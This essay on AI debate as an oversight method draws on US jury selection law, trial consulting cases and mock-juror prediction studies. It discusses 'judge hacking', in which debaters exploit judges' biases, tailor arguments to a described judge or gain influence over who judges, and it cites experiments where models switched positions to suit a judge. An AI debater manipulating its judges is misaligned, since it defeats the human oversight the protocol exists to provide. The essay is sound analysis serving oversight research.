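# Jury selection and jury consulting as evidence on how far an AI debater could gain by targeting its judges

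## How lawyers choose juries and how AI debates are judged

In jury selection, a court and the opposing lawyers decide which members of the public will hear a case. In the United States, each lawyer may remove a limited number of people without giving a reason, and clients with enough at stake often pay consultants to advise on whom to remove.

AI debate is an oversight method in which two AI systems argue opposing answers to a question and a judge, human or machine, decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) opens its account of a debate experiment with an old trial lawyers' maxim: "The case is won or lost in jury selection." If the maxim holds, a debater that could profile its judges, or influence who sat, might win without being right. However, researchers have measured mostly modest gains from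 jury selection in court. This may be because people's decisions are hard to predict, in which case an AI debater would struggle too. Or it may be because courts give lawyers too little data, too few strikes and too little practice, in which case a debater free of those limits would do much better.

### From summons to seated jury

Courts summon people at random from lists of local residents, such as voter rolls and driver records. When a trial needs a jury, the court takes a group of those who turn up and sends them to the courtroom. This group is the panel (lawyers also say "venire"). It is often a poor sample of the area, because outdated lists, low juror pay and long terms of service keep some people away, according to the American Society of Trial Consultants' *ASTC Position Paper on the Elimination of Peremptory Challenges* (2022).

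The judge or the lawyers then question the panel about their experiences, their attitudes and any connection to the case, a stage called voir dire. Some courts send out a written questionnaire first. How much a lawyer learns depends heavily on the judge. Most federal judges and many state judges either ask the questions themselves or tightly limit the lawyers' questioning. The consultants' society regards this as a mistake, though its members earn their living from fuller questioning. But Ford, a critic of the whole practice, agrees in *Modeling the Effects of Peremptory Challenges on Jury Selection and Jury Verdicts* (2010) that a lawyer typically gets only a questionnaire or a brief exchange in court, and that even several hours of questions reveal only so much about dozens of strangers.

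A lawyer who hears something disqualifying can challenge a prospective juror for cause, which means asking the judge to remove the person for a stated reason. There is no limit on the number of these challenges, but the judge has to agree and often doesn't. Many judges ask the person whether they can set the experience or opinion aside, even though people are bad at knowing this about themselves. Details can strengthen a challenge. In an example from the American Society of Trial Consultants, a woman's membership in the defendant's church is a weak reason to remove her, but it would support removal for cause if she has belonged for 37 years, taught him in Sunday school and counts his mother as a close friend.

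To remove anyone else, a lawyer must use a strike (formally, a peremptory challenge), which requires no stated reason. The people left after both sides have finished striking become the jury, usually twelve in a serious criminal trial and as few as six in some others. Consultants themselves point out that "selection" is a slightly misleading word, because neither side can put anyone on a jury. Even if a lawyer spots an ideal juror, the other side may notice too and strike that person.

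Lawyers get few strikes, though they get more when the charge is more serious. The federal numbers below come from Rule 24 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, and the state numbers come from Ford's summary of a 2004 Justice Department survey.

| Charge | Federal courts | State courts (2004) |
|---|---|---|
| Misdemeanour | 3 for each side | 2 to 6 for each side in nearly all states |
| Felony | 10 for the defence, 6 for the prosecution | rarely fewer than 6 for each side; 10 or more is common |
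| Capital case | 20 for each side | mostly 10, 12 or more for each side; from 4 (Virginia) to 25 (Connecticut) |

Forty states gave both sides the same number of strikes in every kind of case, and in the other ten the defence sometimes or always got more. Some of the capital figures are out of date, since Virginia and Connecticut have abolished the death penalty. Judges can also grant extra strikes, for instance when several defendants are tried together, and the totals can then be very high. In one case that Ford cites, the prosecution used 73 and the defence 72.

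### What a lawyer knows when striking

Courts use two main procedures for strikes. Under the struck-jury procedure, voir dire and challenges for cause are completed for the whole panel before either side uses its strikes. Enough people must remain to fill the jury after both sides use all their strikes, so a jury of twelve with ten strikes a side needs 32. Each lawyer then compares all 32 and removes the ten who seem worst for the client. The lawyer may misjudge them, but knows who the alternatives are.

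In the strike-and-replace procedure, which Ford describes as the predominant one, the court fills the jury box, the lawyers question only the people in it and strike some of them, and the court calls replacements, whom the lawyers question in turn. A lawyer can see little about the next person beyond their rough age and perhaps what they are reading. Ford repeats a story from a North Carolina legal newspaper about a lawyer in a malpractice suit against a cardiologist. He struck a nurse and got a physician's husband, then struck the husband and got a cardiology student. By then he had no strikes left and wished he had kept the nurse.

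Some judges like this uncertainty. *Exclusion of Extreme Jurors and Minority Representation* (Moro and Van der Linden, 2022) cites a memorandum on judges' practices in which judges explained that lawyers find it harder to plan their strikes around race when they cannot see the replacements. In the paper's model, though, the procedure is worse at removing people with extreme leanings.

Smaller procedural choices matter as well. Suppose 60 people remain on a struck-jury panel and each side has 12 strikes. If the court has put the panel in order and will seat the first 12 people not struck, only the first 36 could serve, and each lawyer can remove the worst third of them. If the court will instead draw the jury at random from those not struck, any of the 60 could serve, and each lawyer can remove only the worst fifth.

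### What strikes are for, and what the law forbids

Strikes are officially a means of removing "extremes of partiality on both sides", as the Supreme Court put it in *Holland v. Illinois* (1990), which should leave a jury of people open to either case. But Bermant and Shapard (1978), in *The Voir Dire Examination, Juror Challenges, and Adversary Advocacy*, quote a president of the Association of Trial Lawyers of America who wrote that advocates' main interest, "obviously, is to obtain a jury favorable to their clients".

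The two aims fit together only if the sides are about equally good at striking jurors, so that each removes those who most favor the other. Bermant and Shapard call this assumption part of "the adversary myth", though they found some support for it. In a survey of 3,576 state criminal cases, judges rated the opposing lawyers as balanced in 76 percent. That leaves about one case in four with a mismatch, and a lawyer who is good at trials in general may be bad at reading jurors. Ford adds that the official account assumes that an impartial middle group exists, that lawyers can tell who stands outside it, and that the number of extreme people roughly matches the number of strikes.

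A lawyer need not volunteer a reason for a strike, but some reasons are illegal. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court barred prosecutors from striking people because of their race, and later decisions extended the ban to defence lawyers and civil cases. *J.E.B. v. Alabama* (1994) barred strikes based on sex. *Pitchford v. Cain*, a five-to-four Supreme Court decision from May 2026, sets out the current *Batson* test. The objecting side first shows some grounds for suspicion. The side that made the strike then gives a race-neutral reason. Finally, the objector can argue that the reason is a pretext, and the trial judge decides.

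In Pitchford's trial, the prosecutor struck four of the five black members of the panel, one of them for returning to court fifteen minutes late. The Mississippi trial judge accepted the prosecutor's reasons without reaching the last step, and the state's supreme court let that stand. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was unreasonable. Even when a judge follows every step, the rule is hard to apply because a lawyer can nearly always come up with a neutral reason. Both Moro and Van der Linden and the consultants' society consider it difficult to enforce. When it is enforced, it prevents lawyers from selecting jurors by two of the few traits they can observe in almost everyone on the panel.

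A few places no longer allow peremptory strikes. Parliament abolished them for England and Wales in 1988. The Arizona Supreme Court abolished them in August 2021, effective 1 January 2022, which made Arizona the first American state without them, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Jury Selection Changes in Arizona Lead to More Representative Juries*. Judge Jacobs of the state's appeals court wrote in 2023 that parties there "must now rely solely upon strikes for cause". To strike a juror for cause, they have to show that the juror probably cannot be fair.

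Arizona's legislature came close to reversing part of the abolition in 2025. The Arizona State Senate's *Amended Fact Sheet for S.B. 1509* describes how the House of Representatives replaced the text of a bill about a satellite communication system with a right to four strikes for each party in civil cases. The bill died on 27 June 2025, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50's *AZ SB1509* (2025).

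### How an AI debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two debaters each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and training pushes both debaters to win more often. A single model can play both sides, much as programs learn Go by playing against themselves. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true of the judges used, the best way to win is to be honest.

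In one example debate, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the point where the argument ends, without surveying every destination. In a first test with machine players, two debaters argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing it pixel by pixel to a judge that could not see the rest. One debater was honest, and the other had to commit to a lie in advance. The judge was right 88.9 percent of the time when the debaters picked six pixels, compared with 59.4 percent when six were picked at random.

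Irving and colleagues compare AI debate to a legal argument, but note that a lawyer has to argue a given side, whereas a debater chooses its answer and may agree with its opponent. Many later experiments assign the sides, which makes them more like a trial.

The worry about targeting comes from how debaters are trained. If a debater is rewarded for winning, training will reinforce whatever persuades the judges, sound or not, even if the debater has no explicit profile of them. Carro and colleagues use the term "judge hacking" for debaters learning to exploit their judges' biases. The original proposal also recommends saving human time by training a second model to imitate the judges and letting it decide most debates. Such a model would predict how particular people will vote, which is also what lawyers try to do when they pick a jury.

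How much a judge's leaning matters depends on the question. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, people judged debates on scientific and technological topics, and about half of them began with a false belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Individual judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent after it. Debate can overcome a judge's leaning when the question has a factual answer, although many of these judges stayed wrong.

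No pixel or historical record can settle a question such as whether someone should break a promise to obey the law. The argument depends on a premise that the judge either accepts or doesn't, and a debater who knows which can predict much of the verdict. With no answer key, an overseer also can't easily notice when a debater has won by tailoring its argument to the judge. Irving and colleagues recognized this problem in 2018 and asked whether debate could move people away from "initially wrong moral sentiments".

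Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, ran debates on 145 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, with a language model as the judge. Across repeated debates on the same question, the judge picked the same side about 85 percent of the time, even though the debaters changed. They took this as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs strongly influenced its decisions. That's plausible, but they did not measure those beliefs beforehand, and some positions are easier to defend, so a judge with no prior leaning would also choose consistently on those questions.

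### Prediction, selection and tailoring

A party that wants to exploit decision-makers' leanings can do three things. Prediction means estimating how each decision-maker is likely to vote. Selection means changing who decides, by removing or choosing people. Tailoring means changing the argument to suit decision-makers who are already fixed. Prediction helps the party only if it guides selection or tailoring.

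American courts let lawyers predict how jurors will lean, select among them and tailor arguments to them. Lawyers predict from voir dire, sometimes adding public records and public social media posts, and select with strikes. They need no special permission to tailor an opening statement to the jurors who are seated. *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (Naik, 2026) describes consultants who study questionnaires, demographic details and personal impressions, then advise on both strikes and trial strategy. This makes courtroom results hard to interpret, because a win with a consultant's help may be due to a friendlier jury, a better-aimed argument, both or neither.

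Selection and tailoring also have different limits. A lawyer who could predict every vote on a panel of 32 could still remove only ten people, and the opponent would remove ten others. Tailoring has no such limit, but a trial lawyer has to address twelve jurors at once, and an argument that pleases one may put off another. An AI debater with a single judge doesn't have that problem.

In AI debate, whoever designs the protocol decides which of the three a debater can attempt. The 2018 proposal gives debaters no say over who judges, and it suggests a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges as one remedy for bias. In their 2026 experiments Carro and colleagues recorded what each judge believed and kept it from the debaters, which rules out tailoring to the individual, though not to what people in general tend to believe. Other researchers have deliberately let the information through.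 Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested AI judges with assigned personas both with and without personalised debate. And in the 2025 experiment on subjective questions, Carro and colleagues described the judge to a debater before it chose a side, and the models often dropped the position they otherwise favoured for one that suited the description. (The judge did not actually play the character described, so this is evidence that models will tailor and not that tailoring works.)

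Selecting judges would require more of a debater, which would need some influence over the pool of people or models they are drawn from. No standard protocol gives debaters this influence directly, but they could gain it by accident. For example, Irving and colleagues suggest giving more weight to people who are found to judge well. An AI system that helped to produce those ratings would have something close to a lawyer's power to strike jurors.

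## Case reports: famous trials and the consultants' own record

Scientific jury selection means using surveys, questionnaires and statistics to decide which jurors to strike. It became famous through the 1972 trial of the Harrisburg Seven. Fukurai, Butler and Krooth also count the 1968 trial of Huey Newton, a Black Panther, as an example. The early reports of its power were about political trials like these, and often came from consultants who had worked on them.

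### Harrisburg

The government accused Philip Berrigan, a Catholic priest, and six other opponents of the Vietnam War of conspiring to destroy draft records and kidnap Henry Kissinger. It tried them in Harrisburg, a conservative city in Pennsylvania. A group of academics led by the sociologist Jay Schulman volunteered to help the defence select the jury. Cleary reports in *Scientific Jury Selection* that their polling suggested eight in ten registered voters held views unfavourable to the defendants. The group therefore aimed for a jury that would at least be fair.

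Schulman and his colleague Richard Christie, a social psychologist, described the work in a radio interview, MPR's *Jay Schulman and Richard Christie on Wounded Knee trial jury selection* (1974). The team took names at regular intervals from the list of registered voters. About 40 volunteers did 840 short telephone interviews, then 240 long ones face to face. The survey cost the defence about $400, and Christie thought it would have cost at least $100,000 commercially.

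The survey pointed to women and Democrats as good jurors for the defence, and to religious people, college graduates and *Reader's Digest* subscribers as bad ones. A lawyer who associated the anti-war movement with universities might have wrongly expected graduates to be good jurors. But Schulman also said it was impossible to infer what an individual juror was like from facts about a group, such as young Catholics. So the defence seems to have scored each prospective juror on fit with the survey profile, specific information about the person, and the lawyers' own impression, which is how Zeisel and Diamond (1976) understood the system in *The Jury Selection in the Mitchell-Stans Conspiracy Trial*. These scores could conflict. Christie described people who were "demographically bad but come across good", and the team then had to work out whether they were lying or the profile didn't fit them.

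The jury hung on most of the charges and convicted only on a minor one, smuggling letters out of prison. That was a good result for the defense in a hostile city, but it is weaker evidence than it looks that the consultants predicted jurors well. A hung jury means that at least one of the twelve wanted to convict, despite the screening. The government's case also relied on a paid informer, and the consultants thought he came across as a fake.

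Christie had a better story about prediction from Gainesville, Florida, where the team later worked on the trial of a group of Vietnam veterans. One of the jurors, a 26-year-old black man and lifelong resident of the area, correctly predicted how all but one of the white jurors would respond to the arguments. The consultants had made the same mistake. If this is right, the votes in that trial were quite predictable, but a local man with a year of vocational school could predict them about as well as the experts. Christie told the story after the trial, though, and didn't say whether anyone had written down the predictions before the verdict.

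### The Joan Little trial, step by step

In *The Uses of Social Science in Trials with Political and Racial Overtones*, McConahay, Mullin and Frederick give a much fuller account of a case they worked on. In August 1974 a white night jailer died of ice-pick wounds in the cell of Joan Little, a 20-year-old black prisoner in Beaufort County, North Carolina. Little fled, gave herself up and faced a charge of first-degree murder. The main question was whether she had acted in self-defence.

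The consultants began with the list the county used to summon jurors. In a random sample of 141 people from the list, 13.5 percent were black, compared with 30.3 percent of residents eligible to serve. The court refused to dismiss the indictment over this disparity.

They then tried to move the trial. The judge agreed that Little was unlikely to get a fair jury in Beaufort and proposed Pitt, another county in the east of the state. To show that this would gain her nothing, the defence presented telephone surveys of all 23 eastern counties and of Orange County, in the more urban Piedmont region. These were the results for the three counties at issue:

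| Answer | Beaufort | Pitt | Orange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard "a lot" about the case | 76% | 76% | 78% |
| Did not believe that Little killed the jailer in self-defence | 38% | 36% | 18% |
| Believed both that black women have lower morals than white women and that black people are more violent | 63% | 64% | 35% |

The judge moved the trial to Wake County, also in the Piedmont. McConahay and colleagues consider the move the most important thing they did for Little, ahead of any work on individual jurors. That's plausible, because a change of venue replaces the whole population the panel is drawn from, while a strike removes one person. The counterpart in AI debate would be influence over the pool of judges.

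They then turned to jury selection in the usual sense, spending about $35,000 on a random survey of Wake County and a statistical model built from it. A computer program first divided the respondents into groups whose members had similar opinions about Little's guilt. One group might be young Democrats with a college education. The consultants fitted a separate regression equation within each group, since the facts that predict opinion in one group may be useless in another. The useful facts might be sex, income and religious attitudes for the young Democrats, but sex, choice of magazines and preferred presidential candidate for Democrats over 45 with a high-school education. The model then estimated how likely each person was to be willing to vote not guilty before hearing any evidence, which is a leaning in the sense used here. Prospective jurors were much less likely to lie about their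 age or schooling, which the model used, than about the case.

The judge let both sides send a background questionnaire with the jury summons, so the defence could also use the model to estimate how many favourable people were coming before it met any of them. Each side had to accept or reject people one at a time. Because Little's lawyers knew roughly what the replacements would be like, they could let a promising person go early on when better ones were likely to follow. Reporters told the consultants that anyone could have seen that the defence would want health-food waitresses, two of whom ended up on the jury. The consultants replied that there was still room for the waitresses only because the defence hadn't already filled the seats with secretaries and IBM engineers.

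In court, observers rated each person in two more ways. One was for authoritarianism, a personality type that combines deference to authority with a wish to punish people who break conventions. Christie had developed the scale at Harrisburg. It ran from 0 to 30, with a neutral point of 15, and he put the average American at about 20. Other observers scored posture, eye contact, hesitations and tone of voice, and turned them into a rating from one to five of how favourable the person seemed to the defence. The lawyers added their own judgement, Little said how she felt about anyone the team was seriously considering, and a psychic reported on auras. (The consultants were frank about the psychic's publicity value.)

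The team then decided in a huddle. The sources of advice agreed in about 90 percent of cases, but that does not show the advice was accurate. The authoritarianism and body-language scores correlated at −0.79, which the consultants took as a sign that the two measures reinforced each other, though both sets of observers may only have been reacting to the same answers given in the same manner.

The defence used very few strikes, which is perhaps the most surprising detail. When the team decided to reject someone, the lawyers first tried to draw out grounds for a challenge for cause, for example by getting the person to admit that they would hold it against Little if she didn't testify. This worked so well that by the twelfth juror the defence had used only one of its 14 strikes, while the prosecution had used eight of its nine. With so many left, the defence began to reject people if even one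 of the three scientific ratings was bad. The twelve who decided the case had an average authoritarianism score of 12.95, compared with 21.02 for everyone questioned. They took 78 minutes to acquit.

By their own ratings, the consultants changed who sat on the jury, but it is much less clear whether they changed the verdict. They expected their model to be 85 to 95 percent accurate but reported no test of it against jurors' votes. The unanimous acquittal can't provide one, because every juror voted the same way, leaving no difference for the model to predict. The trial judge called the prosecution's case one of the weakest he had seen in more than twenty years, and McConahay and colleagues accept that any jury might have acquitted. They also suggest that their presence could have helped even if they had picked the wrong people. The lawyers may have worked harder because they believed they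 had a new advantage. The jurors, who had heard about the experts from the prosecution, may have felt a bond with the side that chose them, or may have stuck together more because they thought of themselves as specially selected. The first explanation fits Diamond's (1990) conclusion in *Scientific Jury Selection* that the method had produced modest success and more confident lawyers and clients.

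The Little trial still bears on whether courtroom limits or human unpredictability restrict what lawyers can gain from jury selection. Little's team had ten days of voir dire, individual questioning, questionnaires in advance, a well-funded survey and more strikes than it needed. Few lawyers get anything like this. If courtroom limits are the main obstacle, selection should have worked best in a trial like hers, but no second jury heard the case for comparison, so we can't tell whether it did.

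### Mitchell-Stans

In 1974, prosecutors tried John Mitchell, who had been President Nixon's attorney general, and Maurice Stans, who had raised money for Nixon's re-election. They accused the two men of conspiring to impede an investigation of the financier Robert Vesco in return for a $200,000 campaign contribution. The defence used a survey to guide jury selection, and the jury acquitted both men.

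Commentators immediately disagreed about what this meant. On 26 May 1974 the *Washington Post* ran an article headlined "Science: Threatening the Jury Trial", while the *New York Times* printed a different view by Hans Zeisel, a leading researcher on juries. Zeisel and Shari Diamond then studied the selection in detail. The defence promised them a copy of its survey but never sent it, so they could not check how well the profile matched the jurors.

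They did find other things that could have helped the defence. To offset hostile publicity, the judge had doubled the defence's usual allowance to 20 strikes. The prosecution objected that the gap would predetermine the outcome, and ended up with eight strikes instead of its usual six. Each side also got three more for choosing alternate jurors. The defence could therefore remove more than twice as many people as the prosecution, which would have helped it with or without a survey.

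Zeisel and Diamond also asked Mitchell's lawyer about a juror named Choa, whose politics an acquaintance placed "to the right of Ivan the Terrible". The lawyer said he had not looked into Choa's background, and had wanted him because of a remark during voir dire that there were powerful figures from the administration on both sides of the case. The defence got some outside information about other prospective jurors from two reporters, not from a systematic search. This looks more like a good lawyer listening closely, with some luck, than a statistical success. But without the survey, nobody can say how much it contributed.

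### What a run of wins can show

McConahay and colleagues made the strongest statistical argument in the consultants' favour. They knew of 15 trials in which defendants had used these techniques, and all had ended in acquittals or hung juries. If each trial had been a coin toss, the chance of 15 such results would be about 3 in 100,000.

The calculation rules out a coin toss, which isn't a serious rival explanation for the wins. Most of these were not ordinary prosecutions, and the calculation counts a hung jury as a win, which makes winning easier. If weak evidence and good lawyers already gave each defendant a 90 percent chance of avoiding conviction, fifteen wins in a row would happen about one time in five with no help from consultants. At 80 percent, it would still happen about one time in 28. McConahay and colleagues consider only the possibility that conviction was more likely than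 acquittal, which makes the run look even more impressive.

Less spectacular figures have the same problem. Suppose the maker of a program for rating jurors advertises that defendants whose lawyers use it win acquittals in 50 percent of their trials. That could be excellent or terrible, depending on how often those defendants would have won without it. A national average wouldn't help much, because lawyers who buy the program may take stronger cases to trial and plea-bargain the weaker ones. The useful comparison is with trials on similar charges, in the same courts, by lawyers who also wanted the program but didn't get it. Someone would have to assign the program at random among such lawyers and count every trial, including hung juries and results unfavorable to the maker.

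McConahay and colleagues proposed an experiment along these lines in 1977, with three groups of 15 trials. In one group the experts would choose the best jury they could, in another they would endorse whatever the lawyers wanted to do, to reveal any effect on morale, and the third would have no experts. The design is clever, but 15 trials per group is far too few to reliably detect anything but a huge effect, such as acquittals rising from 25 to 80 percent. By the usual statistical standards, telling a 50 percent acquittal rate from a 40 percent one takes nearly 400 trials in each group.

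Without such an experiment, famous wins are mostly evidence of who hires consultants. Gobert (1988) observed in *In Search of the Impartial Jury* that the users were wealthy parties, who could pay, and political activists, whose causes attracted volunteers. Cleary points out that a client who can afford a jury expert can probably afford better lawyers too, and that a lawyer careful enough to hire one is probably careful about everything else. Lawyer quality may matter less than this suggests. In earlier research with Harry Kalven, Zeisel found that a superior lawyer changed the verdict in only about 1 percent of trials, mainly because the two sides were evenly matched in eight out of ten. But a case with a multimillion-dollar budget is not a typical trial, and money also buys investigators and expert witnesses.

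Publicity adds a further bias. *Trial by consultant* (Gay, 1997) mentions the Harrisburg and Mitchell-Stans results as successes and says that consultants helped the winning sides in "scores of high-profile cases", but gives no count of the losing sides they helped. It also notes that confidentiality agreements tend to keep the consultants' exact role quiet. Its account of the O. J. Simpson murder trial shows how little a consultant's reputation may depend on results. Simpson's consultant, Jo-Ellan Dimitrius, won praise for the jury that acquitted him. The prosecution's consultant, Donald Vinson, also gained from the trial, because the lead prosecutor had ignored his advice and lost. Both may have deserved the credit, but a conviction would probably not have hurt Vinson either, since his side would have won.

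Losses sometimes become public. Lat, a columnist for Bloomberg Law, noted in 2024 that Donald Trump hired consultants for both the civil case brought by E. Jean Carroll and his criminal trial over hush money, and lost both. Like Little's acquittal, these defeats don't show whether the consultants helped.

### The trade in 2026

Jury consulting began as volunteer work for radicals and soon became a business. Cleary cites a 1999 estimate of more than 400 firms and $400 million a year. Lat reports that prices now run from tens of thousands of dollars into the millions, and that clients at the top of that range get months of work on the whole case. A firm may survey thousands of local residents and then hold a mock trial over two to four days, with 50 to 100 paid mock jurors who record their reactions on tablets as they listen. The mock jurors then split into smaller juries and deliberate while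 the lawyers watch.

Lawyers use much of this work to choose themes, witnesses and exhibits and to write their opening and closing statements, rather than to decide strikes. Some consultants think this is the more valuable part. In *Scientific Jury Selection*, a review of a book on the subject, the practising consultant Giewat (2008) says "scientific" may be a misnomer and that lawyers may get more "bang for their buck" from work done before the trial than from help with picking jurors. Kristi Harrington, a former judge who now works as a consultant in South Carolina, studies how jurors take in information so that lawyers can fit their arguments to each of them. She advises lawyers to drop sports analogies, because jurors who don't follow sports feel the lawyer isn't talking to them. This is mild tailoring, and a lot of it is just clear explanation.

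*Jury consulting booms in the Carolinas* (Cox, 2026), the source of Harrington's remarks, also describes the Derrick Law Firm in South Carolina, which has six mock courtrooms and records from 26,000 mock jurors. Each juror supplies 107 pieces of information on the intake form alone. For some cases, the firm uses 100 virtual jurors in addition to 12 live ones. AI transcribes the sessions and writes a report on the case from a juror's point of view. The firm also shows its results to insurers to get better settlements, so the data can pay for itself even if it never affects a jury. The claims about the data's value come from the firm's founder, and the other praise in the article comes from consultants and a lawyer who uses one.

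Opponents make claims as well. *The Big Data/AI 'Revolution' Is Driving up Verdicts, Settlements* (Rabb, 2026) describes a brain-injury trial in May in which Nick Kosiavelon, who defends insurers in Massachusetts, faced lawyers from Morgan & Morgan, a national injury firm. He said that within an hour of seeing the list of prospective jurors, they seemed to have each person's social media posts, property records, education and employment on their laptops, and that they quickly decided whom to exclude. He did not know what software they were using, and the firm could not be reached for comment. Insurers and lawyers in the article say some injury firms also test their theories on online mock juries of up to 1,200 people and look for sympathetic courts as well as sympathetic jurors. They blame such methods for rising awards and settlements.

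The insurers have an obvious interest in saying so, and awards can rise for many other reasons. Kosiavelon saw an advantage in information, which may or may not have led to better predictions. Still, if his account is typical, lack of data limits lawyers less than it used to. If that lack kept the gains from jury selection small, the gains should now be growing for the firms that have these tools, and their win rates would be worth examining.

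Firms have little reason to publish their records of wins and losses. Heise and Heise (2026), in *Jury Consultants and Empirical Social Science*, ask what standards of openness should apply to consultants' research. They think private work for a client threatens research integrity less than other empirical social science does, but argue that it still needs some scrutiny, especially the mock-jury studies and surveys, because it aims to influence trials. Their preferred remedy is private contracts, together with better training in law schools so that lawyers know what they are buying. Their argument is about transparency and leaves open whether selection works. The remedy would help clients judge a consultant's methods, but private contracts wouldn't by themselves give outsiders a record of wins and losses to study.

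Many consultants claim less for their work than the famous cases suggest. Renato Stabile, a lawyer and consultant, told Lat that the job is really "deselection". On this view, a consultant mainly has to spot the few dangerous people on a panel, including those who hide their opinions because they want to serve. In Trump's hush-money trial, some prospective jurors said they could be impartial, but their social media posts suggested otherwise. Ian Richardson, a North Carolina lawyer, told Cox that he had more than once confidently kept a juror who became a sceptical foreperson, and that he values a consultant who can talk him out of such choices.

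This claim is easier to believe than a claim to forecast twelve votes. One stubborn juror can hang a jury that has to be unanimous, so removing the right person could matter a great deal even if the consultant can't predict how the other eleven will vote. But the claim is very hard to check from case reports, because a lawyer who strikes someone almost never learns how that person would have voted. Richardson found out about the forepersons because he had kept them on the jury.

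## Prediction studies: forecasting jurors' votes before the trial

In mock-juror studies, researchers ask people about their backgrounds and opinions, give them all the same case, record every person's verdict, and check how well the answers predict the verdicts. The researchers don't strike anyone, and participants usually don't deliberate, so these studies measure prediction separately from selection and tailoring.

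Prediction studies can also help explain why the gains in court look so modest. If forecasts improve a lot with better questions or more data, the limits courts impose are probably a large part of the reason.

### Scoring a forecast

Suppose 100 mock jurors decide a civil case, and 50 vote for the plaintiff (the side that is suing) and 50 for the defendant. Half of the jurors own a business. The owners vote 30 to 20 for the defendant, and the other jurors vote 30 to 20 for the plaintiff. Someone who predicts that owners will side with the defendant and the rest with the plaintiff gets 60 of the 100 votes right.

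That 60 percent has to be compared with the base rate, the accuracy anyone can reach by always predicting the more common verdict. Here the base rate is 50 percent, so knowing whether a juror owns a business adds ten percentage points. Researchers often report a correlation instead, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation in this example is 0.20. They may also report the share of variance explained, which is the square of the correlation and comes to 4 percent here.

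These are all the same result, though 4 percent sounds negligible and ten extra correct calls in every hundred does not. When the votes and the predictions both split evenly, accuracy equals (1 + correlation) / 2, which makes it easy to convert between them:

| Correlation | Variance explained | Accuracy (base rate 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 2% | 57% |
| 0.20 | 4% | 60% |
| 0.30 | 9% | 65% |
| 0.38 | 14% | 69% |
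| 0.63 | 40% | 82% |

Writers on juries sometimes confuse these measures. According to Oostinga and Willmott's *Scientific Jury Selection* (2017), demographic factors on their own "accurately predict as little as 2% of trial verdicts". The figure, which comes from a 1999 handbook, is almost certainly a share of variance. That would mean about 57 correct predictions in 100 when the votes split evenly. If it were literally the share of verdicts predicted correctly, a lawyer could predict the opposite every time and be right 98 percent of the time.

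Accuracy can mislead too, especially when a case is lopsided, because a forecast can help a lawyer choose strikes even when it is no more accurate than predicting the majority's vote for everyone. Suppose 70 of 100 jurors vote for the plaintiff, made up of 30 of the 50 business owners and 40 of the 50 others. Most jurors in both groups favour the plaintiff, so the best prediction for everyone is "plaintiff", and knowing who owns a business doesn't improve accuracy. But it would still help the plaintiff's lawyer decide whom to strike, because 40 percent of the owners will vote for the other side, compared with 20 percent of the rest.

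### Backgrounds and opinions

The early consultants used people's backgrounds to guess their opinions, then used those guesses to predict their votes. A study of people eligible for jury service in St. Louis County, Missouri, suggests that this method loses most of the information. Hepburn (1980), in *The Objective Reality of Evidence and the Utility of Systematic Jury Selection*, drew names at random from the voter roll and interviewed 305 people at home. Each read a six-page summary of a real murder trial, in which the prosecution accused a young black man of killing a police officer and the defence argued that the police had invented evidence. About 37 percent voted guilty, 50 percent voted not guilty and 13 percent couldn't decide.

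Hepburn had nine background facts about each person, including age, sex, race, education, occupation and military service. Together they explained 8 percent of the variance in verdicts. This figure is too high, because he fitted and tested the equation on the same 305 people, and with nine variables some of the fit is due to chance. The standard statistical correction lowers it to about 5 percent. Only age and military service were individually linked to the verdict in a reliable way. Race was related to people's attitudes towards the police, but hardly at all to how they voted.

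Hepburn also asked nine opinion questions, four about the police and five about punishment. One was whether people agreed that "the police today have too much power". The police questions correlated with the verdict at 0.30 and the punishment questions at 0.29. Based on his figures, the two sets together explained between 14 and 15 percent of the variance, nearly twice as much as nine background facts did, even before any correction for chance.

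Opinions have to be relevant to the case, though. Criminal Legal News describes a questionnaire that measures six kinds of juror bias. Scores for conviction proneness, a general readiness to convict, were more strongly related to people's verdicts before deliberation than scores for confidence in the legal system or belief that some people are born criminals. Scores for cynicism about the defence and racial bias were not significantly related to those verdicts, although many lawyers would surely want to know both.

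*The Impact of Minimal Versus Extended Voir Dire and Judicial Rehabilitation* (Salerno, Campbell and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct evidence on questioning. It reports three experiments with 2,041 online participants. Each experiment used a different civil case: an insurer acting in bad faith, a wrongful birth and a missed diagnosis. Some participants answered no questions beforehand. Others answered the minimal questions many judges ask, about their experience of the legal system and whether they thought they were biased. The rest answered extended questions about their attitudes to civil lawsuits, to the kinds of people and companies involved and to the relevant law.

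Neither demographics nor the minimal questions predicted people's decisions, but most of the extended questions predicted both verdicts and damages. Some participants went through judicial rehabilitation, in which a judge tries to get people to put their biases aside. Afterwards they said they were less biased, but their attitudes influenced their decisions as much as before. A judge who relies on such assurances will therefore keep biased people whom better questions would have identified.

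According to The Fred Files, a podcast that interviewed three of the researchers, the extended questions identified 42 percent of the mock jurors as potentially excludable, while the minimal questions identified fewer than 2 percent. These figures measure how many people the questions flagged, but not how many of them would have voted the way a lawyer feared. With 2,041 participants, researchers can also detect quite weak relationships, so we can't infer from the word "predicted" how often a lawyer would have been right.

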